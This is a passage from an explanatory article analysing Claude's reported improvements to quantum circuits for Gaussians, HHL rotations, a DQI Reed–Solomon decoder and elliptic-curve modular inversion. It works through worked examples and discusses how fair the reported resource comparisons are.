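The eight building blocks come from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. Gu and colleagues point out that in many practical problems, a few such subroutines use most of the computing resources, so improving one can noticeably reduce the resources the whole algorithm needs.

Press coverage has focused on four of the eight building blocks. Their improvement figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other.

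| Building block | Larger algorithm | Reported improvement | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian function | Chemistry simulation | 39-fold | Combined cost |
| Angle rotation | HHL, for linear equations | 32-fold | Combined cost |
| Reed–Solomon decoder | DQI, for optimization | About 12-fold | Gates in the decoder's most expensive part |
| Point addition, including modular inversion | Attack on elliptic-curve cryptography | 17-fold | Gates in one variant, which uses 12% more qubits than the most compact earlier circuit |

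The last two figures are from Antipov, and the first two are from other press accounts of the paper.

### Seven tasks or eight?

The paper claims reductions in both qubits and gates for seven of the eight tasks. Some readers took Anthropic's post to claim both reductions for all eight. In the summary at the top of the post, Anthropic writes only that it gave Claude eight specifications and that Claude found designs that "improve on the best published circuits". That is compatible with the paper, because a circuit can be an improvement without reducing both qubits and gates.

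Suppose one known circuit for a task uses 1,000 gates and 100 qubits, and another uses 5,000 gates and 60 qubits. A new circuit with 1,200 gates and 70 qubits has the lowest product of gates and qubits, but it uses more gates than the first and more qubits than the second. Modular inversion is a similar case. 林 notes that published designs for point addition range from few gates and many qubits to many gates and few qubits, and that the team therefore gives no single baseline or improvement factor in its documentation.

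The seven reductions in both gates and qubits are stronger results in one respect, because a circuit that needs less of both is better under any reasonable way of weighing the two. A comparison based only on gates multiplied by qubits could put the older circuits at a disadvantage, since their designers weren't necessarily trying to minimise that product.

### What a 39-fold reduction means

The improvement in combined cost is the improvement in gates multiplied by the improvement in qubits. Many different pairs give 39:

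| Reduction in qubits | Reduction in Toffoli gates | Reduction in combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 35-fold | 39-fold |
| 2-fold | 19.5-fold | 39-fold |
| 3-fold | 13-fold | 39-fold |
| 6.2-fold | 6.2-fold | 39-fold |

The Gaussian is one of the seven tasks in which both counts fell, so its gate count must have fallen by less than a factor of 39. By the same reasoning, the gate count for the HHL rotation fell by less than a factor of 32.

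The effect on a complete algorithm is smaller still. If a building block accounts for 80 of every 100 gates in an algorithm and a new design for that block needs 13 times fewer, the total falls from 100 gates to 20 + 80/13, or about 26. The whole algorithm then needs about 3.8 times fewer gates.

### The Gaussian function

A Gaussian is the bell-shaped curve e^(−x²), usually stretched or shifted to fit the problem. Chemists often describe the cloud of electrons around an atom as a sum of Gaussians, partly because multiplying two of them gives another Gaussian, which makes many calculations easier. A quantum simulation may need the function's value at many positions in superposition. The circuit has to perform the step

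|x⟩|0⟩ → |x⟩|f(x)⟩,

where f(x) is close to e^(−x²), and leave every temporary qubit at 0.

"Fixed-point" means that each number has a set number of bits after the binary point. At x = 0.5, the true value is 0.77880…. With four bits after the point, the nearest number is 12/16, or 0.75. With twelve bits, it is 3190/4096, or about 0.77881. The exact value has infinitely many digits for every fixed-point input except 0, so any circuit can only approximate the function, and the resources it needs depend heavily on how accurate it must be.

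A made-up version of the task shows where large reductions in resources can come from. In it, x ranges from 0 to 4 and is stored in 16 bits, and the answer has 12 bits. The resource counts below are rounded. The designs use textbook techniques, and Claude's circuit may use others.

The most direct approach is to store all the answers in a table. Quantum read-only memory, or QROM, loads an entry from a table of ordinary data into a quantum register, even when the address is in superposition. Gu and colleagues list it among the standard building blocks of quantum algorithms. A simple QROM circuit goes through the addresses in turn and needs about one Toffoli gate per entry, or about 65,536 for a 16-bit input.

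A faster version loads several neighbouring entries at once and then swaps the right one into place. With blocks of 16 entries, the circuit goes through 65,536/16 = 4,096 blocks, and the swaps take another 15 × 12 = 180 Toffoli gates. It also needs enough qubits to hold all 16 entries.

Another approach uses the algebra of exponentials. The circuit first computes y = x² and keeps 16 bits of it. It then splits y into a high part h, made of the first eight bits, and a low part l, made of the rest. Since

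e^(−y) = e^(−h) × e^(−l),

two tables of 256 entries can replace the table of 65,536. For y = 2.3, the high part is 2.25 and the low part is about 0.05. The tables give roughly 0.1054 and 0.9512, and their product is 0.1003, the correct value of e^(−2.3). The lookups need about 512 Toffoli gates, and the two multiplications need up to 256 each. Clearing the temporary values might double the total to around 2,000.

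| Design | Toffoli count | Qubits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large table | 65,536 | 28 | 1.8 million |
| Large table, 16 entries at a time | 4,276 | 208 | 0.9 million |
| Large table, 64 entries at a time | 1,780 | 784 | 1.4 million |
| Two small tables and multiplication | about 2,000 | about 100 | 0.2 million |

(The figures for the large tables leave out a few helper qubits and the cost of clearing the unused entries.)

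Loading 64 entries at a time cuts the gate count 37-fold, but it needs so many qubits that the combined measure of gates and qubits improves only 1.3-fold. For the two small tables, that measure improves about ninefold.

That ninefold gain comes partly from accepting lower accuracy. The large table holds precomputed answers, so its only error is the final rounding, about 0.0001. The circuit with two small tables rounds y, both table entries and the product, and these errors can add up to about 0.0007. Carrying four more bits through the calculation makes the two designs nearly equal in accuracy, but each small table then needs 1,024 entries, and the gain falls to less than fourfold. Splitting y into three parts instead of two would recover much of the loss.

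The limited precision also allows a smaller table. When x is above about 3, e^(−x²) is less than half the smallest step a 12-bit answer can represent, so the answer rounds to 0. This happens for a quarter of the inputs in the example. The table for the high part then needs only about 145 entries instead of 256, and the circuit is still correct to the required precision on every input.

### The HHL rotation

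HHL is a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations, named after Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd, who published it in 2009. It prepares a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of the solution vector.

A system of equations can be written as Ax = b, where A is a table (matrix) of coefficients, b holds the known values and x the unknown ones. For the matrices that HHL handles directly, there are directions in which A only stretches or shrinks a vector, by a factor called an eigenvalue. Splitting b into components along these directions and dividing each component by its eigenvalue gives the components of x.

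Take this small system:

- 0.75x + 0.25y = 1
- 0.25x + 0.75y = 0

The special directions are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue ½. The right-hand side, (1, 0), equals ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1). Dividing each part by its eigenvalue gives ½(1, 1) + 1(1, −1) = (1.5, −0.5), which solves both equations.

HHL does the same thing with amplitudes:

1. It prepares a state whose amplitudes are proportional to b.
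2. For each component, it writes the eigenvalue λ into a register.
3. It rotates an extra qubit from |0⟩ so that its amplitude for 1 becomes C/λ, where C is a constant no larger than the smallest eigenvalue.
4. It uncomputes λ and measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining state holds the solution.

The third step, the building block in question, performs the division. In the example, C can be ½. The amplitude for measuring 1 is then ½ for the component with eigenvalue 1, and 1 for the component with eigenvalue ½. The second component is now twice as large as the first, as it should be. The measurement succeeds with probability ½(¼ + 1) = 5/8.

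Rotating by an angle θ gives an amplitude of sin(θ/2), so the circuit needs

θ = 2 arcsin(C/λ).

The angles in the example are 60° and 180°. A circuit that follows the formula literally divides C by λ, computes an arcsine, applies the rotation, and then runs the arithmetic in reverse to clear its temporary values. Division and arcsine both require many multiplications or large tables. An obvious alternative is to approximate θ as a single function of λ, which avoids storing C/λ.

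The number format also matters, because a circuit that stores the angle as a fraction of a full turn doesn't have to convert it to other units. The first bit stands for half a turn, the second for a quarter and so on, so each bit can control one fixed rotation.

How the specification measures error can make an even bigger difference. The arcsine is very steep near its upper end. When C/λ rises from 0.99 to 1, the angle jumps by 16°, compared with 1.3° when it rises from 0.49 to 0.50. Approximating the steep part accurately takes extra work, but HHL hardly benefits from it. An error of one degree near 180° changes the useful amplitude from 1 to 0.99996, while the same error near 60° changes it by almost 0.008. A circuit can therefore use fewer resources if the specification limits the error in the amplitude rather than in the angle.

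A designer could also avoid the steep part by choosing a smaller C. With C = ¼ in the example, no angle exceeds 60°, but the chance of success falls from 5/8 to 5/32. The surrounding algorithm then has to run about four times as often, or about twice as often with a standard technique called amplitude amplification. A 32-fold saving in the rotation would therefore be worth less if the new circuit used a smaller C than the older one.

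### Where savings can come from

Gu and colleagues note that recent progress on such circuits has come from changing the arithmetic, the way numbers are stored and the reversible implementation together. The savings fall into four broad kinds:

- **A different classical algorithm.** The new decoder replaces a procedure whose steps depend on the data with one that repeats similar steps a fixed number of times. The modular-inversion circuit uses divsteps, which had previously been impractical in reversible form.
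- **A cheaper way of storing numbers.** Storing angles as fractions of a turn is a simple example.
- **Less precision.** The circuit keeps only as many bits as the specification requires.
- **No provision for rare inputs.** The modular-inversion circuit stops before its slowest inputs have finished, and the decoder reserves 19 qubits for exceptional values where the worst case would take hundreds.

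Changing the algorithm can save resources even if the circuit must be right on every input, but ignoring rare inputs requires a failure budget. 林 reports that some of the tasks have one.

Low precision and occasional failure are both permitted forms of error, but a slightly inaccurate answer on every input can do far less damage to a quantum algorithm than a badly wrong answer on a few. When a circuit fails completely on 0.02% of its inputs, the fidelity drops by about 0.04%. If instead every rotation angle is off by 0.001 radians, and the algorithm clears the stored angle afterwards, the overlap between the intended and actual state of the rotated qubit is cos(0.0005), and the fidelity drops by only 0.000025%.

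HHL is an exception when the eigenvalues cover a wide range. If the largest is 100 times the smallest and C equals the smallest, the amplitude for the largest is 0.01. An angle error of 0.001 radians changes that amplitude by 5%. This matters when most of b lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, because the solution then consists mainly of these small amplitudes.

### Were the older circuits built to the same standard?

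Precision strongly affects the product of a circuit's Toffoli gate count and qubit count. Multiplying two n-bit numbers the usual way takes roughly n² Toffoli gates, and the registers need a number of qubits proportional to n, so the product grows roughly as n³ for a circuit dominated by multiplication. Halving the number of bits makes it eight times smaller without any improvement in the design. Going from 54 bits to 16 would make it about 38 times smaller, which is nearly all of the improvement reported for the Gaussian.

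The 39-fold and 32-fold figures are therefore fair measures of better design only if the old and new circuits meet the same requirements and are counted by the same rules. Both circuits should accept the same range of inputs, have the same largest error and the same failure allowance, if any, and return their temporary qubits to 0.

A published circuit often differs in at least one of these respects because its designers made it for another application. The fairest way to compare the two is to rebuild the older method to the new specification and count its resources again. If the older method was designed to be more accurate than the task requires, the rebuilt version will need fewer resources.

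Even when the comparison is on equal terms, the size of an improvement depends on how much effort went into the older circuit. A subroutine that researchers have optimized for years leaves less room for improvement than one designed once, as a small part of a larger algorithm, and never revisited. A large improvement may therefore be partly due to a neglected baseline. Improving a neglected circuit is just as useful to anyone who needs the subroutine, but it is weaker evidence that Claude can outdo specialists who have worked hard on the same problem.

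## How did Claude shrink the decoder used in quantum optimization?

Decoded Quantum Interferometry (DQI) is a quantum algorithm for problems in which the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. It turns such a problem into one of correcting errors in a coded message. Because the decoder uses most of DQI's resources, Google researchers had published an optimized design a year before Claude's, so the older circuit was probably not neglected. Claude replaced the decoder's main procedure with a different one and, according to Antipov, cut the number of gates in the decoder's most resource-intensive part about 12-fold.

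### From optimization to decoding

*Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025) applies DQI to Optimal Polynomial Intersection. In this problem, each of many points has a set of allowed values, and the task is to find a low-degree polynomial that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible.

A tiny problem of this kind involves choosing two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 6. For each y from 1 to 6, the remainder of ay + by² after division by 7 should be in a given set of three values. There are only 49 choices of a and b, so a computer can try them all.

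Google's main example has 70 unknowns with 4,096 possible values each, and 4,095 constraints. A random guess satisfies about 2,015 of them. A simple classical method, which satisfies 70 constraints and leaves the rest to chance, gets about 2,050. One run of DQI averages about 2,360, and about 17 runs are enough to find a solution that satisfies 2,393. The best classical attack known to the researchers would need more than 10²³ attempts to match that. The researchers call the example "essentially a contrived problem" and accept that someone may find a faster classical method. Its main attraction is that an ordinary computer can easily check a solution.

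DQI prepares a superposition of all possible solutions in which the good ones have large amplitudes. If x is a solution and f(x) is the number of constraints it satisfies minus the number it doesn't, the state is

Σ P(f(x)) |x⟩,

where P is a polynomial that makes the amplitude large when f(x) is large. Measuring this state is therefore likely to give a good solution.

The state is easier to build from its Fourier transform, which describes it as a sum of waves. In the small problem, the constraint at point y depends only on ay + by², so its waves all have frequencies of the form (ey, ey²), where e is an integer from 0 to 6. If P has degree ℓ, the state contains products of up to ℓ constraints, and multiplying constraints adds their frequencies. Each frequency in the state therefore comes from choosing at most ℓ constraints and giving each a nonzero value of e.

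A list of a few positions with a nonzero number at each is also how coding theorists describe the errors in a message. They call the combined frequency the syndrome. DQI uses this connection as follows:

1. It prepares a superposition of error patterns.
2. It computes the syndrome of each pattern in a second register.
3. It works out the pattern from the syndrome and uses the result to clear the first register.
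4. It applies an inverse Fourier transform to the syndromes and measures them.

The decoder does the third step. Without it, each syndrome would stay entangled with its error pattern, and the waves could not interfere. The leftover value in the three-bit AND causes the same problem, but the error pattern is much harder to clear.

The circuit by Khattar, Shutty and colleagues produces one error at a time in a 12-qubit register, adds that error's contribution to the syndrome and then measures the register. This avoids storing the whole error pattern, which would take 4,095 × 12 = 49,140 qubits. The measurements can leave unwanted minus signs, so the circuit still has to decode the syndrome to find which signs to correct.

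A better decoder also gives better solutions. The number of errors it can correct sets the highest degree P can have, and a higher degree favours good solutions more strongly.

### Finding one error modulo 7

The error patterns in this problem belong to a Reed–Solomon code. This kind of code protects a message by treating it as a polynomial and sending the polynomial's values at more points than the receiver needs to reconstruct it.

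Take the polynomial f(X) = X. Its values at the positions 1 to 6 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Two sums serve as checks:

- Multiply each value by its position and add the results.
- Multiply each value by the square of its position and add the results.

For a correct message, both sums are divisible by 7. Now suppose the value at position 2 changes from 2 to 5, an error of 3. The sums become 97 and 453, which leave remainders of 6 and 5. These two remainders are the syndromes. They depend only on the error, because the correct message contributes 0:

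S₁ = 3 × 2 = 6

S₂ = 3 × 2² = 12, which leaves 5.

Dividing S₂ by S₁ cancels the error's value and leaves its locator, the number that identifies its position. Here the locator is 5/6 modulo 7. The inverse of 6 modulo 7 is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36 leaves a remainder of 1, so 5/6 becomes 5 × 6 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 2. The locator is therefore 2, and the error's value is S₁/2 = 6/2 = 3.

Simple division no longer works with several errors, because each syndrome then mixes contributions from all of them. But the syndromes still follow a fixed rule. For errors at positions X₁ and X₂, each syndrome follows from the previous two:

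Sₖ = (X₁ + X₂)Sₖ₋₁ − X₁X₂Sₖ₋₂.

The coefficients of this rule form the error-locator polynomial. For the single error at position 2, the rule is Sₖ = 2Sₖ₋₁ and the polynomial is 1 − 2z. Finding the rule takes two syndromes per error, so the 70 syndromes in Google's example are enough for up to 35 errors.

Once the decoder has the polynomial, it tests every position for errors and then calculates their values. These steps mostly multiply numbers in superposition by known constants. Google's example uses a number system of 12-bit strings, in which this takes only CNOT gates. Finding the polynomial, however, requires multiplying two numbers that are both in superposition, which takes many Toffoli gates.

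### Why Euclid's algorithm is awkward

The earlier design finds the error-locator polynomial with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which repeatedly divides one polynomial by another and continues with the remainder. For the error at position 2, it divides z² by 5z + 6, whose coefficients are the two syndromes. Modulo 7, the quotient is 3z + 2 and the remainder is 2. Dividing the quotient by 2 gives 1 + 5z, or 1 − 2z.

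Long division removes one power of z at a time, and the number of subtractions depends on the data. This division took two. If the divisor's leading coefficient were 0, the division would take more, and there might be fewer divisions later. An ordinary program moves on whenever it finishes a division, but in a superposition, some inputs would be starting a new division while others were still in the middle of the old one.

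Khattar, Shutty and colleagues handle this with a counter that tracks each input's progress. The circuit repeats one block of gates that can perform any step of the procedure, and the counter controls what the block does to each input. For n syndromes, finding the polynomial takes about 3n² multiplications between numbers in superposition, or about 14,700 for n = 70. The circuit also needs many controlled swaps and additions to keep everything aligned.

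They also considered a version based on Bernstein and Yang's method, which has a fixed number of simple steps, but Euclid's algorithm was better for this problem. The Bernstein–Yang version would need only about n² = 4,900 multiplications to process the syndromes, but it produces a list of steps instead of the polynomial's coefficients. Testing the 4,095 positions would therefore take about 573,000 more multiplications between numbers in superposition.

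### How Berlekamp–Massey works

Claude chose the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which repeats similar steps a fixed number of times and still gives the polynomial's coefficients. It reads the syndromes one by one, so 70 syndromes take 70 steps, whatever their values. At each step, it uses its current rule to predict the next syndrome, then corrects the rule if the prediction is wrong.

In the example modulo 7, the rule has the form "multiply the previous syndrome by c". Before reading anything, the algorithm predicts 0. The first syndrome is 6, so the prediction is off by 6, and the algorithm sets c to 6. The next step goes like this:

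1. **Predict:** 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves 1.
2. **Compare:** the actual syndrome is 5, so the discrepancy is 4.
3. **Scale:** dividing by the earlier discrepancy gives 4/6, which is 3 modulo 7.
4. **Correct:** c becomes 6 + 3 = 9, which leaves 2.

The new c is the error locator. For longer codes, the algorithm also keeps an older rule for correcting the current one. When the current rule has to become longer, the version from before the correction replaces the older rule. Whether this happens depends on the data, but the circuit can handle it with a controlled swap at the same place in every step, which keeps all inputs synchronized.

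On typical inputs, the current rule has about half as many coefficients as the number of syndromes read so far. Making predictions and corrections for all n syndromes therefore takes roughly n²/2 multiplications, or 2,450 for n = 70. That's about a sixth of the 14,700 in Google's version of Euclid's algorithm, though the comparison is rough because a reversible circuit also has to clear its temporary values.

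### What the circuit has to clear

After each step, the discrepancy is still in a temporary register. If the circuit has stored the uncorrected rule as the older rule, it can use that rule to recompute the discrepancy and clear the register.

Otherwise, the uncorrected rule is gone. The corrected rule predicts the syndrome exactly, so in the example it would give a discrepancy of 0 instead of 4. The circuit has to recover the original discrepancy some other way or keep it. Keeping a 12-bit value for half of the 70 steps would take 420 qubits. The circuit must also clear its record of whether it swapped the rules.

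Khattar, Shutty and colleagues describe a similar problem with fixed-step versions of Euclid's algorithm. These versions use fewer gates, but each step leaves values that the circuit cannot immediately clear, so the number of qubits grows. Berlekamp–Massey could easily have had the same problem.

### Room for one exceptional value

Antipov reports that almost every run in Claude's 403 million simulations needed room for at most one exceptional intermediate value. The circuit can therefore reserve 19 qubits instead of hundreds and still fail only about once in 10,000 runs.

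A rough calculation shows why two exceptional values in one run would be so rare. Suppose an exceptional value occurs when a number that is normally nonzero happens to be 0. If that number has 4,096 possible values, this happens about once in 4,096 tries. With 35 opportunities per run, about one run in 120 has an exceptional value, and about one in 28,000 has two or more. With 70 opportunities, about one run in 7,000 has two or more. The failure rate that Antipov reports is between the last two estimates.

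At that rate, 403 million simulations would include about 40,000 failures, enough to measure the failure rate to within about 1%, while 100,000 simulations would include only about 10. The large number of simulations therefore helped in deciding how much storage to leave out.

### What the 12-fold reduction covers

Besides the 12-fold reduction in gates, Claude's decoder needs fewer qubits than the earlier design. The saving in qubits may depend on the storage finding, because a circuit that reserved hundreds of qubits for the worst case might have needed more qubits than the earlier design in exchange for fewer gates.

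The 12-fold figure applies only to the most resource-intensive part of the decoder, where Berlekamp–Massey replaces Euclid's algorithm. DQI also has to prepare the error patterns, compute their syndromes, and find the positions and values of the errors. Google's complete circuit needs about 5.72 million Toffoli gates per run. If, for illustration, 5 million of these were in the part that Claude replaced, a 12-fold cut there would bring the total down to about 1.14 million, a fivefold reduction.

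The 5.72 million figure comes from a November 2026 revision of Google's paper. Gu and colleagues had posted their paper a month earlier, so their comparison could only use an earlier design.

### Does the failure rate matter?

Because DQI decodes a superposition of error patterns, the decoder's failures cause a small flaw in every run instead of ruining one run in 10,000. The flaw affects patterns that together have about 1/10,000 of the probability.

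The flaw does the most harm if it reverses the sign of all these patterns. Let p be the chance that a perfect run gives a good enough solution, and ε the total probability of the patterns that fail. The chance with the flawed decoder is then at least

(√p − 2√ε)².

In Google's example, p is about 1/17 and ε would be 0.0001. The formula gives 0.0495, so the expected number of runs rises from 17 to about 20 at most. It would rise that far only if the wrong signs interfered with the good solutions in the most damaging way possible. If the failures are unrelated to the good solutions, the number of runs will hardly change.

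An ordinary computer can also count how many constraints each solution satisfies and discard the bad ones. Someone using DQI could just rerun the algorithm after a failure, so the failure rate is very likely harmless here.

This depends on the simulations using error patterns with the same probabilities as in DQI, including patterns with fewer than the maximum number of errors. For these, Berlekamp–Massey finds the right rule early, and every later discrepancy is 0. A storage scheme that treated each of those zeros as exceptional would run out of space far more often than in a test using only patterns with the maximum number of errors.

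### Old algorithms in a new circuit

Both decoding methods are decades old. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (2026) also relies on conventional Reed–Solomon decoding, citing Berlekamp (1968) and Massey (1969). Khattar, Shutty and colleagues mention Berlekamp–Massey as a possible decoder for DQI, but built theirs with Euclid's algorithm.

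Saving qubits by ignoring rare cases also has a precedent. Early quantum circuits for Euclid's algorithm, by Phillip Kaye, John Proos and Christof Zalka, stored quotients in a small register because large quotients are rare, and accepted a small error. The Google team later removed this source of error by storing the quotient in space that is always free in another register. Claude's decoder also accepts occasional failures, but it uses a different algorithm, and its failure rate was measured by simulation.

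The new part is the reversible circuit, which combines Berlekamp–Massey with a very small reserve for exceptional values. A specialist could have had the same idea, since the techniques it combines were already available. But making it work required a way to clear the temporary values without losing the savings, and the result used far fewer gates than a design that experts had recently worked hard to optimize.

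## What mathematics did Claude derive for modular inversion?

In the decoder, clearing temporary values was one difficulty among several. In modular inversion, it is the main one.

Point addition requires the slope of the line through two points, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and dividing modulo a prime p means multiplying by an inverse. Modulo 7, for example, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

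Euclid's algorithm finds the inverse by repeated division. Dividing 7 by 3 gives 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, so 1 = 7 − 2 × 3. Modulo 7, 7 is 0, so −2 × 3 = 1 and the inverse of 3 is −2, which is the same as 5. Larger numbers need many divisions, and the length of each depends on the input, so the method is as awkward in a quantum circuit here as it was in the decoder.

### The divstep rule

Bernstein and Yang designed divsteps for ordinary cryptographic software, in which a running time that depends on a secret number can leak that number. The method keeps three integers. At the start, f is the prime, g is the number to invert and δ is 1. Each step changes them as follows:

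- If δ is positive and g is odd, (δ, f, g) becomes (1 − δ, g, (g − f)/2).
- Otherwise, (δ, f, g) becomes (1 + δ, f, (g + (g mod 2)f)/2).

The second line covers two cases, because g mod 2 is 1 if g is odd and 0 if g is even. This gives three branches:

- **Swap:** g is odd and δ is positive. The old g becomes the new f.
- **Add:** g is odd and δ is zero or negative. The step adds f to g and halves the result.
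- **Halve:** g is even, and the step only halves it.

The halving is always exact because f stays odd and the sum or difference of two odd numbers is even. The steps preserve the greatest common divisor of f and g, apart from its sign. This divisor is 1 for a prime and a smaller positive number, so f is 1 or −1 when g reaches 0.

To get the inverse, the method also tracks two coefficients, v and r, such that f = vx and g = rx modulo p, where x is the original input. At the start, v is 0 because f is p, and r is 1 because g is x. Each step changes v and r in the same way as f and g, with halving done modulo p. When p is 7, halving means multiplying by 4, because 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

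For p = 7 and x = 3, the method takes five steps:

| Step | Branch | δ | f | g | v | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Swap | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Halve | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Swap | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Halve | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Swap | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, f is −1 and v is 2, so −1 = 2 × 3 modulo 7. Changing the sign of both sides gives 1 = −2 × 3, so the inverse of 3 is again −2, which is 5 modulo 7.

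### Why divsteps suit a fixed circuit

The inversion circuit in *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017) uses an older method by Burton Kaliski, which also works by halving and subtracting. It runs 2n rounds for an n-bit prime, or 512 for a 256-bit prime. According to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), reversible versions of Kaliski's method need a flag that switches off the remaining rounds once the computation for an input has finished, and a counter that counts the active rounds.

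Divsteps need no such flag, because once g is 0, every further step takes the halve branch, which increases only δ and leaves f, g, v and r unchanged.

The choice of branch in a divstep is also simple, since it depends only on the lowest bit of g and the sign of δ, a small number that roughly estimates how many bits longer f is than g. Methods like Kaliski's instead compare two long numbers in each round, for example to check whether f is smaller than g, as Bernstein, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating and verifying constant-time modular inversion*. On a quantum computer, comparing two 256-bit numbers takes about 256 Toffoli gates, so one comparison in each of 512 rounds would take about 131,000.

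### Three ways back

It is harder to run a divstep backwards. After the first step in the table, the state is δ = 0, f = 3 and g = −2. Three different states lead there:

| Branch taken | Earlier δ | Earlier f | Earlier g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Add | −1 | 3 | −7 |
| Halve | −1 | 3 | −4 |

A reversible circuit can't merge three states into one, so it has to keep something that distinguishes them. The obvious solution is to record at each step whether g was odd and whether a swap took place, using one qubit for each. Over the 533 steps of Claude's circuit, this takes 1,066 qubits. Even a record with one qubit per step, together with two 256-bit numbers, would take 533 + 512 = 1,045 qubits, more than the 935 in Claude's entire compact point-addition circuit.

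Earlier designs had the same problem. *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020) compares the 2017 circuit with one that Proos and Zalka based on Euclid's long division. The 2017 inversion leaves about 2n extra qubits in use, roughly one per round, or 512 for a 256-bit prime. The Proos–Zalka inversion leaves only a number proportional to log n, but the 2020 paper uses the 2017 method because Proos–Zalka needs more than twice as many T gates and more than twice the depth, the number of layers of gates that must run one after another.

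Euclid's algorithm can run with so little storage because a circuit can recalculate past quotients from the coefficients. To invert 3 modulo 7, the algorithm divides 7 by 3 and then 3 by 1, with quotients of 2 and 3. The coefficients of 3 are 0, 1, −2 and 7. Without their signs, the last two are 2 and 7, and 7/2 rounded down is 3, the last quotient. The circuit can then use the recalculated quotient to clear the stored copy. This works because the coefficients normally grow in size from one division to the next. If the input is greater than half of p, however, the first two nonzero coefficients are 1 and −1, and rounding down makes the second quotient too large by 1. A circuit can avoid this by inverting p minus the input and changing the sign of the answer.

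The coefficients in divsteps don't grow in order like this. Each step depends on the lowest bit of g, not directly on the sizes of the numbers.

### Recovering the branches

Claude's solution was to recover past branches from the numbers the circuit still has. This is always possible in principle because f = vx modulo p, so the current f and v determine the original input x, and x determines every step that followed. But computing x and rerunning the whole method would take far too many gates. A useful rule has to identify the last branch using few gates, so that the circuit can undo one step at a time.

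林 describes this principle in words, based on the notes in the released code. The divstep rule also implies exact relations that show how such recovery can work, though Claude's formulas may take a different form.

Start with the coefficients, but avoid fractions. After n steps, let V be 2ⁿ times v and R be 2ⁿ times r, both kept as ordinary integers without taking remainders modulo p. They start at V = 0 and R = 1 and change as follows:

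| Branch | New V | New R |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 2R | R − V |
| Add | 2V | R + V |
| Halve | 2V | R |

These numbers satisfy an identity at every step:

Rf − Vg = p.

It holds at the start, where R = 1, f = p and V = 0. A swap preserves it, because

(R − V)g − 2R(g − f)/2 = Rg − Vg − Rg + Rf = Rf − Vg.

The same kind of calculation works for the other two branches.

The second-lowest bit of V identifies the swaps, because it is 1 after a swap and 0 otherwise. V is always even, because it starts at 0 and each step makes it twice some integer. R is always odd, because it starts at 1 and changes only by adding or subtracting V. After a swap, the new V is 2R, which is twice an odd number and so leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. After either of the other branches, the new V is twice an even number, so it is a multiple of 4.

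A circuit that holds V in this form can read that bit with a CNOT gate, so it needs neither a separate record of the swaps nor Toffoli gates to recover them. The rule holds for every odd p, every input and any number of steps.

Inverting 5 modulo 7 is a good test because it uses all three branches:

| Step | Branch | δ | f | g | V | R | Rf − Vg | V divided by 4 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
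| Start | | 1 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 7 | |
| 1 | Swap | 0 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | Add | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | Halve | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | Swap | −1 | 1 | −2 | 6 | −5 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | Halve | 0 | 1 | −1 | 12 | −5 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | Add | 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The last column is 2 after the two swaps and 0 after the other steps. At the end, 24 = 2⁶ × v modulo 7. Since 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, v is 24 modulo 7, which is 3. This is the inverse of 5 because 5 × 3 = 15, which also leaves a remainder of 1.

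When g is 0 and f is 1 or −1, the identity reduces to Rf = p, so R must be p or −p. V then holds the answer, and everything else left in the registers is the same for every input, apart from a sign and δ.

In this version, though, V can grow larger than p and so needs extra space. It reaches 24 in the example, and it would double with each further step after g reached 0. Some of the space can come from f and g, which need fewer bits as they shrink. Reducing V modulo p would also save space, but it would lose the bit that identifies a swap.

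### Add or halve?

It takes more work to tell the add and halve branches apart. After step 2 in the table, f = 5, g = 2, V = 4 and R = 3. The one-bit test rules out a swap, which leaves two possible earlier states:

| Branch taken | Earlier g | Earlier V | Earlier R | Rf − Vg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | −1 | 2 | 1 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Halve | 4 | 2 | 3 | 15 − 8 = 7 |

Both satisfy the identity, and both have an even V and an odd R.

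A swap leaves δ at 0 or below, and an add leaves it at 1 or below. So if δ is 2 or more, the last step must have been a halve, as in step 3. Checking this takes only a few gates because δ is small.

A rule based on size could decide the remaining cases. In the two possible earlier states, R is 1 or 3, and the true value is the smaller one. The rule would choose the state whose R is closer to 0, or the halve if there is a tie. Together with the check on δ, this gives the right branch at every step for all six nonzero inputs modulo 7.

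It fails for other primes. Inverting 19 modulo 23 leads to the following state after six steps:

δ = 1, f = −5, g = −1, V = −12 and R = −7.

The earlier R was −7 if the last step was a halve and −1 if it was an add. The rule therefore gives an add, but g was −2 and the step was a halve.

Antipov reports that Claude's first rules also worked only for small examples. The size rule shows why Claude then had to turn to algebra. It works modulo 7 because V and R can take only a small range of values there, while the one-bit rule for swaps holds for a reason that applies to all sizes.

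Testing a rule numerically before trying to prove it is still useful. A computer can find the failure modulo 23 almost instantly, whereas a failed proof attempt could leave it unclear whether the rule or the argument was wrong.

### Which choices are worth storing?

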